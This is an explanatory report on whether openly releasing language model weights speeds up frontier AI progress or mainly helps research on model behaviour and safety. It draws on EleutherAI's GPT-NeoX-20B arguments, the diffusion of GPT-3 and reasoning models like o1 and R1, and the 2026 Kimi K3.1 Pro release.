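# Does open release of language models speed up frontier AI progress, or only research on how models behave?

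## What is released, and what kinds of progress could a release affect?

Open release of a language model means letting anyone download the model, and sometimes the materials used to make it. A language model is a computer program that learns from text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the companies behind them keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers give their models away. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, formed in July 2020 to build a public replica of OpenAI's GPT-3, so that a model of that kind would be open to "public use, study, and scrutiny" (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). The group has also argued that such releases do little to make the strongest models stronger. To test that claim, we first need to know how developers make a model and which parts of it they can release.

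### How developers make a language model

Language models are trained on text, including web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts as a huge list of random numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each next token in the text, and computers adjust the numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely. The final numbers are the model's weights. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model, inspect its workings and train it further. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) at Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, reported pre-training a model with 1 trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens.

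Pre-training often includes further phases after the main run. For its Olmo 3 model, the Allen Institute for AI followed the main run with a shorter one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Another phase taught the model to handle long documents.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers add those abilities in post-training, the training that comes after the first large run on text. They usually begin with worked examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They may then use pairs of better and worse answers, and go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can take a lot of computing. Moonshot made its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro,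 by giving an earlier model, K3, much more post-training, with tasks from hundreds of domains. The score on the company's internal test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This is called distillation, and it does not require the stronger model's weights, because paying customers can collect its outputs too.

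### What compute, data, methods and engineers contribute

*Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) separates the inputs to a model (computing power, data and algorithmic insight) from the know-how for turning them into a working system.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer uses to train a model. More compute allows a larger model, more training text, or both. By Huang's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations and Meta's OPT (2022) took about 4.3 × 10²³, nearly 290 times as many. Kimi K2's pre-training in 2025 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per token for each weight in use. This estimate counts only 32 billion of K2's trillion weights because the model uses only that many on any one token.

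Data sets what there is to learn. The quantity matters and so does the choice, as the extra run for Olmo 3 illustrates.

Methods are a model's design and training recipe, and they determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, reports a gain of about 2.5 times in "scaling efficiency" from K2 to K3, though this is the company's own figure. Researchers often combine compute and methods into a single measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

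Getting a large training run to work at all takes engineering knowledge that published papers tend to leave out. Meta released OPT with a 114-page logbook that recorded hardware faults and sudden jumps in error during training. Huang also interviewed a member of the team that trained BLOOM, a large volunteer-built model from the same year, who said there was so little public information on training at that scale that the team tried everything it could think of and kept what worked.

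### What a developer can make public

The least a developer can disclose is that a model exists and reaches a certain score. Rivals then learn that the result is possible, but not how to achieve it.

A paper that describes a method gives other developers more or less complete instructions. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, tried to rebuild the largest GPT-2 from OpenAI's paper before the company had released that version. The paper left out some of the details he needed, and his model was clearly weaker, as Huang recounts. A good description of a single component can be more useful. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one case, Kimi Delta Attention, a Moonshot design that lets a model keep track of a long text without its memory growing with every token. Another developer tried it in place of a rival design in test models of 5 to 15 billion weights, and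 mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The developer then adopted the design for its own model, without needing Moonshot's weights.

Developers can also release a model's weights, training code and training data, though they withhold the code and data more often than they withhold papers. An open-weight release makes the weights publicly downloadable, with or without the code and data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights, and that nobody can reproduce such a model from scratch without the training data and code.

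A fully open release includes the weights, the training data, the code and a full account of the training. For Olmo 3, the developers published the tokens they trained on, the 9-trillion-token pool from which the main run's data came, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Instella-MoE, released in September 2026, is a more recent example. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the training code. Instella-MoE is small, with 16 billion weights compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

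Finally, a developer can sell access through an API, which lets customers send text to the model and receive its answers. Customers of a closed model like this never receive the weights and cannot inspect its internals, but they can still use its answers to train another model through distillation.

These items overlap in practice, because weights are useless without a configuration file that specifies how the parts of the model fit together, and that file reveals some of the method. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of model design, analyzes K3 from its public configuration, which specifies 93 layers, 69 with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with a more conventional kind of attention. The same analysis was impossible for another flagship model, which its developer had only previewed that July. A configuration file does not contain the training data or the reasons for the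 design choices.

### One release in detail: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and opened paid access on 23 October 2026, then published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For the twelve days in between, people could use the model through the API but could not download its weights.

The weights come under Moonshot's own licence. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year needs a separate agreement. The release of K3 in July had already made much of the method public. *Kimi K3*, a third-party inventory by Diogenes, lists a 47-page technical report and six engineering repositories under permissive licences. The repositories include code for the attention design, a library for spreading the model over many chips,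 and the platform on which Moonshot ran simulated tasks during reinforcement learning.

Moonshot did not release K3's training data. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts K3 for its customers, lists the data's size, collection and labelling as "Undisclosed", based on Moonshot's model card. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says Moonshot published its methodology for collecting the data, but concludes that outsiders still could not rebuild the model. The same data is missing for K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from training to limit misuse. It reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems on a hard internal security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

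Having the files is also not enough to use them. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from a Chinese technology site, estimates that the weights fill about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and about 1.4 after heavy compression. A single home computer cannot realistically run a model that large, so only people with access to much more powerful hardware can study it closely.

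### Frontier and followers

The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given date, released or not. A follower is a developer whose best model is less capable than frontier models. In November 2026, the newest flagships of the large American companies included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All were available only through an API, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

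By this definition Moonshot is a follower, though the order varies by test. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which is based on real users' sessions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, it scored 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions, Astra led 65.8 to 39.4. Open-weight models in general have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a tracker from the research organisation Epoch AI.

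Leading developers sometimes release weights too, but not those of their best models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept the training data and methods behind its most advanced systems secret.

Releasing a model that trails the frontier can raise the frontier only through what other people do with the model or because of it.

### Two kinds of research

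Capabilities research is meant to make the strongest models stronger. Research on behaviour covers what existing models do, how they work inside, where they fail and how people can steer them. *Represented but misread* (2026) is a clear example of work on behaviour. It compares six open-weight models, with 4 to 12 billion weights each, before and after post-training to find out how this training changes the way a model uses information it already holds. For three of the six, the developers had published checkpoints after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could follow the change step by step. They could not have done this through an API that offers only the finished model.

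Both definitions classify research by its purpose, but its effect may be different. Someone who finds out which step of post-training damages a model has also found a step worth repairing. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is a clear example of this overlap. Its experiments use only public models and data, and it aims in part to understand what happens when training rewards a model for succeeding at least once in several attempts instead of on a single one. It also provides a way to convert existing training methods to that goal. The researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that "post-training of frontier models may be accelerated" as a result. Whether to classify the paper as research on behaviour or capabilities is partly a matter of taste. Judging the effect of open release requires knowing whether a leading developer used the result and got a better model than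 it would have had anyway.

### The question as a counterfactual

So the question is this: would the best model of a given later date be weaker had the release not happened? Write F(t) for the capability of the best model in existence at date t, and F₀(t) for what that capability would have been in a world where everything ran the same up to the day of the release and the release then did not take place. The counterfactual effect of the release on the frontier is

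F(t) − F₀(t).

If it is positive, the release sped up frontier progress, at least as of that date. One can also measure the speedup in time. For example, if a model as good as June's best would have arrived in July without the release, the release brought it forward by a month.

Nobody can observe F₀, so fast progress after a release is weak evidence that the release had an effect, because progress may have been just as fast without it. Heavy use of a released model is also weak evidence. If Moonshot had not released K3.1 Pro, many of its users would have downloaded another open-weight model, perhaps a slightly worse one. The effect of the release is only the difference between the progress made with K3.1 Pro available and the progress that would have been made with those substitutes. The effect could be much larger if the comparison is with a world that had no open releases since 2019, rather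 than one missing a single release, because those substitutes would not exist either.

The same test applies to each item a developer can disclose. For example, what would have happened if Moonshot had published its technical report but withheld the weights, or had announced only its scores? If the report alone would have produced an effect, that effect is not an argument against releasing the weights.

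A release could strengthen later frontier models in four ways. Researchers could use the released model to discover better methods, which the leading developers then adopt. Less advanced developers could build on the model and start to catch up, pressing the leaders to move faster. The release could lead companies, investors or governments to spend more on compute and data. Engineers could use the model to learn how to train and run large models, then bring those skills to frontier developers.

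## What is the argument that release does not speed up frontier models?

EleutherAI argued in 2021 and 2022 that releasing its own large model would do very little for frontier companies, which already had better models. They also knew the most useful lesson, that making a language model much bigger makes it much better, because OpenAI had published it in the GPT-3 paper in 2020. On this view, a release mostly helps researchers who have no strong model of their own to study.

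### EleutherAI's 2021 post

EleutherAI made its case for release in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, while it was still working on its public replica of GPT-3. Much of the post is about safety research. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI system able to transform society would be a scaled-up language model with no radically new idea in its design. If so, researchers could prepare by studying models the size of GPT-3, which already existed and had not caused a catastrophe. Some of that research, especially interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), requires the weights. Small models would not be enough, because some abilities appear only at larger sizes.

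EleutherAI claimed that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened the moment OpenAI published the paper: "The only secret was that it was possible." The paper showed that GPT-3 was simple to build in principle. Performance also seemed to follow scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve as it grows. A developer with enough money could therefore get a similar model by buying more compute, even if OpenAI released nothing else. EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate that its lead over replications was about six months at best, and listed six large models from other groups. EleutherAI also reasoned that if volunteers using donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could.

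The 99% figure is a judgment, and EleutherAI gave no calculation for it. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Megatron-LM, one of the six models, dates from 2019, before the GPT-3 paper, so its developers cannot have learned from that paper that large models were worth building. The volunteers had also not yet built a model of GPT-3's size, and the one they released the next year had 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion.

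"Damage" also covers more than faster progress. In this part of the post, EleutherAI was mainly answering the worry that dangerous people would get hold of the technology. Applying the claim to the frontier also requires assuming that a developer who can rebuild a model from a paper has little use for its weights. That is reasonable for the largest companies. But the claim also implies that publishing a result can have a very large effect, so anyone who accepts the 99% figure has a reason to keep new breakthroughs quiet as well as a reason to release models that repeat old results.

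### The two reasons in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper

EleutherAI released the weights and training code for GPT-NeoX-20B, along with checkpoints from every 1,000 steps of training. In its announcement, EleutherAI (2022) said it hoped wider access to models of this size would help research on using AI safely.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, gave two reasons for expecting the model to contribute little to capabilities research. First, the organisations pursuing such research most aggressively had already built stronger models. Second, the most important knowledge for advancing capabilities was that scaling up language models was possible at all, whereas the implementation was "very fungible", meaning that one working version could replace another with little loss. As evidence, they pointed to the many groups that had built their own large models in the previous two years.

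The model's developers expected its release to help mainly people with less funding and infrastructure, and called this a key factor in their decision to release it. Few small labs or independent researchers could afford to train a large model, but they could run this one on two high-end gaming graphics cards. The developers also cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models as research that previous releases had made possible.

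That text dates from April 2022. In a February version, Black and colleagues gave the same two reasons, but wrote that the leading organisations were unlikely to benefit because the model "significantly trails the state of the art". In April they wrote that these organisations had more powerful models of their own. The later wording is more careful because it limits the argument to companies that are already ahead of the release. A model can trail the state of the art and still be better than anything a particular company has.

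The case for the release also broadened. In February it rested on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and on the danger of catastrophe if that research fails. By April, Black and colleagues had added research on the harms of existing systems and explicitly argued that the release helps people with less funding.

In an appendix on capabilities research in the April text, Black and colleagues begin to distinguish research that "seeks to push the current state-of-the-art" from another kind, but the sentence breaks off before they name the other kind. The argument that release helps one kind of research a lot and the other very little depends on this distinction, even though some papers belong to both kinds.

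### The argument as a series of premises

The argument has six premises. Black and colleagues state the last four. The first two are implicit in their remark that large models take a lot of engineering and capital, and in EleutherAI's earlier claim that developers can scale up by spending more money.

| | Premise | What it concerns | Must the released model trail the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
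| 1 | Developers make stronger models mainly by adding compute, data and engineering talent. | Inputs to training | No |
| 2 | The weights of an existing model supply little of these. | Weights | Mostly, because a better model could also supply training data |
| 3 | The leading developers already have stronger models, so they learn little from the released one. | Weights | Yes |
| 4 | The most important thing to know is that scaling works, and published results have already revealed it. | Published results | No, but the model must not demonstrate something new |
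| 5 | Many developers can build a working implementation themselves, so another public one changes little. | Published methods and code | No |
| 6 | People without a strong model of their own gain most from the release, and many of them study behaviour and safety. | Weights | Yes, because otherwise the leaders would gain too |

The conclusion is that the release does little to speed up frontier models but helps research on how models behave a good deal. In the notation of the previous section, F(t) − F₀(t) is close to zero.

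The claim that existing weights do not relieve the main shortages is strongest for pre-training. A developer training a larger model normally starts from random numbers, so having a smaller model's weights does not reduce the compute needed. Weights also do not supply chips, or engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, so someone else's finished model does not shorten a company's wait for either.

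The claim is weaker for post-training, which starts from a pre-trained model. A released model saves developers the cost of pre-training and lets many more people try new training methods and ways of prompting. A leading company already has a better model, so it does not need the saving, but it could benefit from what those people discover. How much this matters depends partly on how much frontier progress comes from better methods rather than compute.

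### How far behind the model was

GPT-NeoX-20B clearly trailed the frontier, as the argument requires. Black and colleagues ranked it as the thirteenth-largest language model of its type, and the largest had more than 500 billion weights. It was weaker than the largest GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold through its API, even though the GPT-3 paper was nearly two years old. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-NeoX-20B answered 26% of the questions on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On two-digit addition it scored 57% and GPT-3 scored 77%. It beat GPT-3 on some tests, including two-digit subtraction, where it scored 68% and GPT-3 scored 58%.

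The training run was also small. Black and colleagues planned 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 470 billion tokens. That comes to about 5.7 × 10²² operations by the rule of thumb applied earlier to Kimi K2, which is less than a seventh of what Meta used for OPT the same year. A company that could already train a much larger model had little reason to build on these weights.

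Black and colleagues made their argument about a model that was well behind the frontier. The largest open-weight releases of 2026 are much closer to the frontier, and whether Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6 Astra performs better depends on the test. A company can therefore have the stronger model overall and still learn from an open one, a case the original argument does not cover.

Open release also benefits different groups than it used to. GPT-NeoX-20B could run on two graphics cards. Black and colleagues noted, however, that training it further took much more computing power, and that wide access to models therefore required wide access to hardware. K3.1 Pro is so large that a university group with little money may not be able to run it, while a well-funded competitor can.

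### What the two reasons leave open

Even if knowing that scaling works was the single most important piece of knowledge, everything else could still matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that it accounted for 40% of the progress after GPT-3, and that ten smaller discoveries accounted for 6% each. It would be by far the most important item, but 60% of the progress would have come from the others. The rest would add little only if something like the 99% figure were true.

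Developers also needed to learn only once that larger models worked better. Every leading company knew this by 2022, so it could not explain why one later moved ahead of another. Whether a later release speeds up the frontier depends on whether it reveals something the leaders do not yet know. A model that trails the frontier can do that if it contains a better method.

GPT-NeoX-20B came with details of this kind. Each layer of a language model normally does its two main calculations one after the other. Black and colleagues did them at the same time, which in an earlier EleutherAI codebase had raised training speed by 15% with similar results early in training. They also described a way of encoding word order that had worked well for them, and reported that training on some duplicated data did no visible harm. A company with a stronger model may not have known all of this, but it could learn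 it from the paper and the code, so these details are not an argument against releasing the weights.

The claim that implementations are easy to replace also seems to conflict with EleutherAI's own experience. In the February version of the paper, Black and colleagues called many aspects of training large models "effectively a folk art", known only to staff at a few private companies. EleutherAI's announcement described a "year-long odyssey" of late chip deliveries, technical problems and debugging. The claim can still be true of large companies, which have the resources to rediscover these techniques, while volunteers may lose a year doing so. If so, a public implementation helps a small team much more than a frontier developer, which is consistent with the conclusion about the frontier, but "fungible" is too strong a word.

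A bigger gap is that both reasons cover only what leading companies could get directly from the model, but these companies also read other people's research. If a release allows a hundred more groups to run experiments, some of the results may be useful at the frontier, even if no frontier company downloads the model. Black and colleagues partly recognised this when they proposed using language models to help automate alignment research and warned that such work "also risks accelerating capabilities research". They also listed the study of how capabilities scale among the fields that open access would advance, and they said that knowledge about scaling had done the most to drive capabilities research.

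### The objection about time for safety work

If safety researchers can use a released model, so can everyone else. EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describes the model as intended primarily for research, but the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and research for any purpose. Critics could therefore accept every claim about the release's value for safety and still worry that it would bring dangerous systems closer, leaving less time to make them safe.

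In February 2022, Black and colleagues themselves worried that faster capabilities research "may place further time pressure on solving the alignment problem", and wrote that alignment research was already far behind. They argued that nobody could realistically stop all capabilities research, so it made sense to do work that advances alignment more than capabilities. They expected this to reduce the risk overall.

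A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Let f be the share of the necessary safety work that researchers would finish before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a release permanently speeds up safety work by a proportion s and capabilities by a proportion c. Researchers then work 1 + s times as fast, but the time they have shrinks by a factor of 1 + c, so the share they finish becomes

f × (1 + s) / (1 + c).

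This is larger than f only if s is larger than c. If f is 50%, a release that speeds up safety work by 10% and capabilities by 2% raises it to about 54%. Swapping the two speedups lowers it to about 46%.

The calculation helps EleutherAI in one respect, because the same amount of outside help is a larger proportional gain for a small field than for a large one. Black and colleagues noted that far fewer people at the leading companies worked on alignment than on capabilities. But they did not estimate how much release speeds up either field, and most people who download a model may not use it for safety. Their case depends on the effect on capabilities being very small, which depends on how far the model trails the frontier and what outsiders discover with it.

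### The limits EleutherAI set

EleutherAI never argued that every model should be open. In the 2021 post, it wrote that it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. That is more than 350 times the size of Kimi K3, so no known open release comes close. But the limit depends more on whether a model is unprecedented than on any particular size. EleutherAI was confident that a GPT-3-sized model was not catastrophically dangerous because one already existed. The first developer to reach a new level of capability does not have that evidence.

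A year later, Black and colleagues were just as explicit that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". They urged anyone releasing powerful models or advancing the frontier to think carefully about what to release, how and when. This passage is the same in the February and April versions.

Two of EleutherAI's founders also started Conjecture, an AI safety company with a more closed publication policy. The two approaches are consistent if the main danger lies in revealing that something new is possible. In that case, it makes sense to release a model that repeats a known result but keep quiet about a discovery that other developers have not made.

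## Did earlier breakthroughs spread through released weights or through published results?

Releasing copies of known models while keeping discoveries private makes sense only if rival developers are held back mainly by not knowing what works. We can check this against two breakthroughs, because OpenAI disclosed different things about each. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but did not release the weights. In September 2024 it announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and described the results but little of the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model called R1, along with its weights and an account of its training.

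### Who caught up with GPT-3

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was the first to surpass GPT-3. Its model Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of nine case studies Ben Cottier carried out in 2022. DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year.

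The publicly known models took longer or were much weaker. About six months after GPT-3, a group from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a Chinese model with 2.6 billion weights, about 1.5% of GPT-3's size, according to Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*. Huawei followed with PanGu-α, which had more weights than GPT-3 but was trained with about a sixth of the compute, so it was probably weaker.

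| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute (10²³ operations) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 | Not released |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 0.5 | Largest version not released |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | about 5, very uncertain | Not released |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.8 | Not released |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | about 25 | Not released |
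| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 4.3 | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | about 4 | Anyone |

Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, and it took 23 months. Its model, OPT-175B, scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests that both developers had used, which Rethink Priorities counted as a match. Later evidence suggests that OPT-175B and BLOOM were clearly weaker than GPT-3 overall. Cottier was 90% confident that, as late as November 2022, nobody could simply download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

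DeepMind and Google both built models that outperformed GPT-3 before anyone had released the weights of a comparable model, so the breakthrough cannot have reached them through released weights.

According to EleutherAI, OpenAI estimated that its lead over replications would be about six months at best. That was reasonable for one very well-equipped rival, DeepMind, which needed seven months, but much too short for everyone else. It took a year for a developer to announce a model that was plausibly as strong, and nearly two years for one to complete a deliberate copy. OpenAI had also held back its paper, which Rethink Priorities estimated could have been ready four months sooner. Counting from then, OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was closer to eleven months.

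### What the other developers lacked

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the ability to collect the data. In Cottier's judgment, they had not realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictable the gains from scaling would be. Once they did, they built their own models. This supports EleutherAI's premise for the companies that matter most to the frontier.

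Knowing from OpenAI's paper that scaling worked was not enough for other developers to build models like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's kind up to 2022 was developed by, or in collaboration with, a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million in capital. EleutherAI, for example, had free use of chips from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, but there were too few for a model of GPT-3's size.

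The cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell quickly. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and Meta about $1.7 million on OPT-175B's. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Experiments and failed runs brought the totals to roughly $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. A larger budget could also make up for inexperience. Only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill to reproduce GPT-3 by 2022 with about $2 million for compute. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough.

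These figures are rough. Many of Cottier's ranges span a factor of ten, and he based several conclusions on intuition as well as evidence, though he consulted about 30 people, including 17 with experience developing large language models.

### What the published details were worth

The GPT-3 paper described the model's design and its hyperparameters, which are settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Finding good settings takes many trial runs. Rethink Priorities estimated that publishing the hyperparameters saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the total compute, with a range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings for GPT-NeoX-20B and may have saved a month by doing so.

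OpenAI did not publish its training code. Cottier guessed that the lack of public code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, since Meta had more people and resources. Difficulty getting enough training data may have delayed EleutherAI by another month. He doubted that anything OpenAI published about GPT-3, apart from the basic insight, made a significant difference to Google or DeepMind.

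Other companies gradually supplied what OpenAI had withheld. In 2019, NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, code for training large models on many chips at once, and in 2021 researchers explained how to extend the approach to thousands of chips. Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, all used the code. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) calls this a diffusion cascade, in which tools, data and smaller models from many sources fill in the missing parts until other developers can build the closed model themselves.

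OPT-175B is weak evidence that an announcement is enough for another lab to reproduce a model. By the time Meta's engineers built it, they had OpenAI's paper, NVIDIA's code, much better chips and two years of other people's publications. They still did not have the weights of a comparable model, so this extra help does not weaken the finding that GPT-3's advances spread without released weights.

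### How much time the GPT-3 paper saved its rivals

DeepMind might have built Gopher even without the GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that the team had started scaling up its language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, though he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The seven months between GPT-3 and Gopher therefore don't measure how much time the paper saved DeepMind.

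To estimate the saving, Cottier first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people would have expected, and combined three answers:

- Past trends in training compute would have put a model of that size in June 2022, 25 months after the paper. He gave this a weight of 30%, because it predicted an average model and GPT-3 was unusually large.
- Allowing for the fact that the largest models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend, the date became July 2020, only two months after the paper. This had a weight of 50%.
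- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year early. This had a weight of 20%.

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

He then settled on a lower best guess, that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. The lower figure fits Irving's account of a project already under way. However, how the three answers are weighted matters a great deal, since they range from two months to more than two years.

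The six-month gain is also a gain to two companies. The frontier could have gained less, because OpenAI might have had the best model anyway. But PaLM was much stronger than GPT-3 when Google announced it, so bringing PaLM forward probably brought the frontier forward too. If so, publishing GPT-3's results sped up frontier progress without any release of weights.

It is harder to say which disclosure set off the rush. OpenAI's scaling laws, published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, already implied that a much larger model would be better, but they did not have the same effect. GPT-3 also got little public attention at first. Google searches for it stayed at 1% or 2% of their eventual peak for about six weeks, then shot up in July, when people with early access to the API began posting examples of what the model could do, including writing working code. Cottier ranked publicity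 as the most important factor in speeding up the followers, though he could not separate its effect on DeepMind and Google from that of the GPT-3 paper or of inside knowledge.

That is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's 99% figure for the paper. Developers had to notice the result and believe it, and using the model may have convinced some who would have ignored the paper.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI published much less about o1. The model writes out a long chain of thought, a series of working steps, before answering. OpenAI said that it had trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, and that results kept improving with more training or more time to think. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. The announcement included a few complete chains of thought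 as examples. OpenAI did not describe its algorithm, training problems or data, and it showed customers only summaries of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI opened access to a preview of o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the same exam and the newer version of o1 available by then solved 79.2%. Özcan and colleagues also describe the two companies' models from early 2025 as comparable.

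The real interval was shorter, because DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November, about ten weeks after o1. DeepSeek may have started work on that preview before OpenAI announced o1.

DeepSeek did have a head start on the method. In February 2024 it had published a way of doing reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, which it later used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, then receives the score

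Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in four is correct, the correct answer scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The method saves a lot of compute because it needs no second model to judge the answers. It works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the results.

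From outside OpenAI, DeepSeek could learn the main ingredients of the method as well as its result: reinforcement learning on long chains of thought produced a very large gain, which continued with more compute. DeepSeek may also have used distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this, while DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Either way, customers never saw o1's full reasoning, and no one outside OpenAI had o1's weights.

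### Reasoning models before and after R1

Other laboratories also produced reasoning models quickly. Before R1 came out, Alibaba released the weights of QwQ, a smaller model, in late November 2024, and Google opened access to a reasoning version of Gemini in December. Moonshot AI published a paper on its model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after R1, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later. Both models could reason at length. Both companies very likely started work before DeepSeek published its paper, because five weeks is barely enough time to design, train and test such a model. R1 may still have affected their release dates or some late choices in training.

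DeepSeek's paper also helped by reporting what hadn't worked well. After o1, many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI relied on elaborate searches through possible steps, or on a separate model that graded each step. DeepSeek reported trying both without much success. It got a long way with a simpler method, rewarding a pre-trained model for correct final answers in the right format. In one experiment, this alone raised the score on the olympiad exam from 15.6% to 71%. Reading the paper could have saved another team months of work on step-by-step grading.

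However, DeepSeek's paper deserves less credit because Moonshot's also reported strong results from a simple form of reinforcement learning, without elaborate search or step-by-step grading. Had DeepSeek published nothing, other developers could have learned much of the same lesson from Moonshot's paper that week. R1's weights had no comparable substitute, because Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi k1.5 and Alibaba's model was considerably weaker. The weights therefore probably mattered more than the method to researchers who wanted a strong reasoning model to study.

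### Separating announcement, method and weights

Well-funded developers caught up with both GPT-3 and o1 without the weights. They had a detailed method for GPT-3, but only results and a rough idea of the method for o1. This is good evidence for the part of EleutherAI's argument that concerns capable competitors.

In these two episodes, withholding weights did not stop the breakthrough from spreading, but it is unclear how much it slowed the spread. No developer received o1's weights, so there is no group to compare with the developers who worked without them. If DeepSeek could have downloaded o1 in September 2024, it might have released R1 in October.

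DeepSeek released R1's method and weights on the same day, so either could have helped when a later model improved, as could the developer's own research. Measuring the method's effect would require knowing what a laboratory planned to train before 20 January 2025, what it changed after reading the paper, and how long that change would otherwise have taken, but outsiders rarely see such plans. The short gaps between reasoning models show only that several laboratories were already close.

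The choice of cases may also exaggerate how much an announcement alone helps rivals. GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of a known design, and o1 relied on training methods that other laboratories were already using, so rivals who learned that these projects had worked could guess roughly how to proceed. If a breakthrough depended on an unexpected trick, they might be stuck for years, and the announcement would help them much less than the method would.

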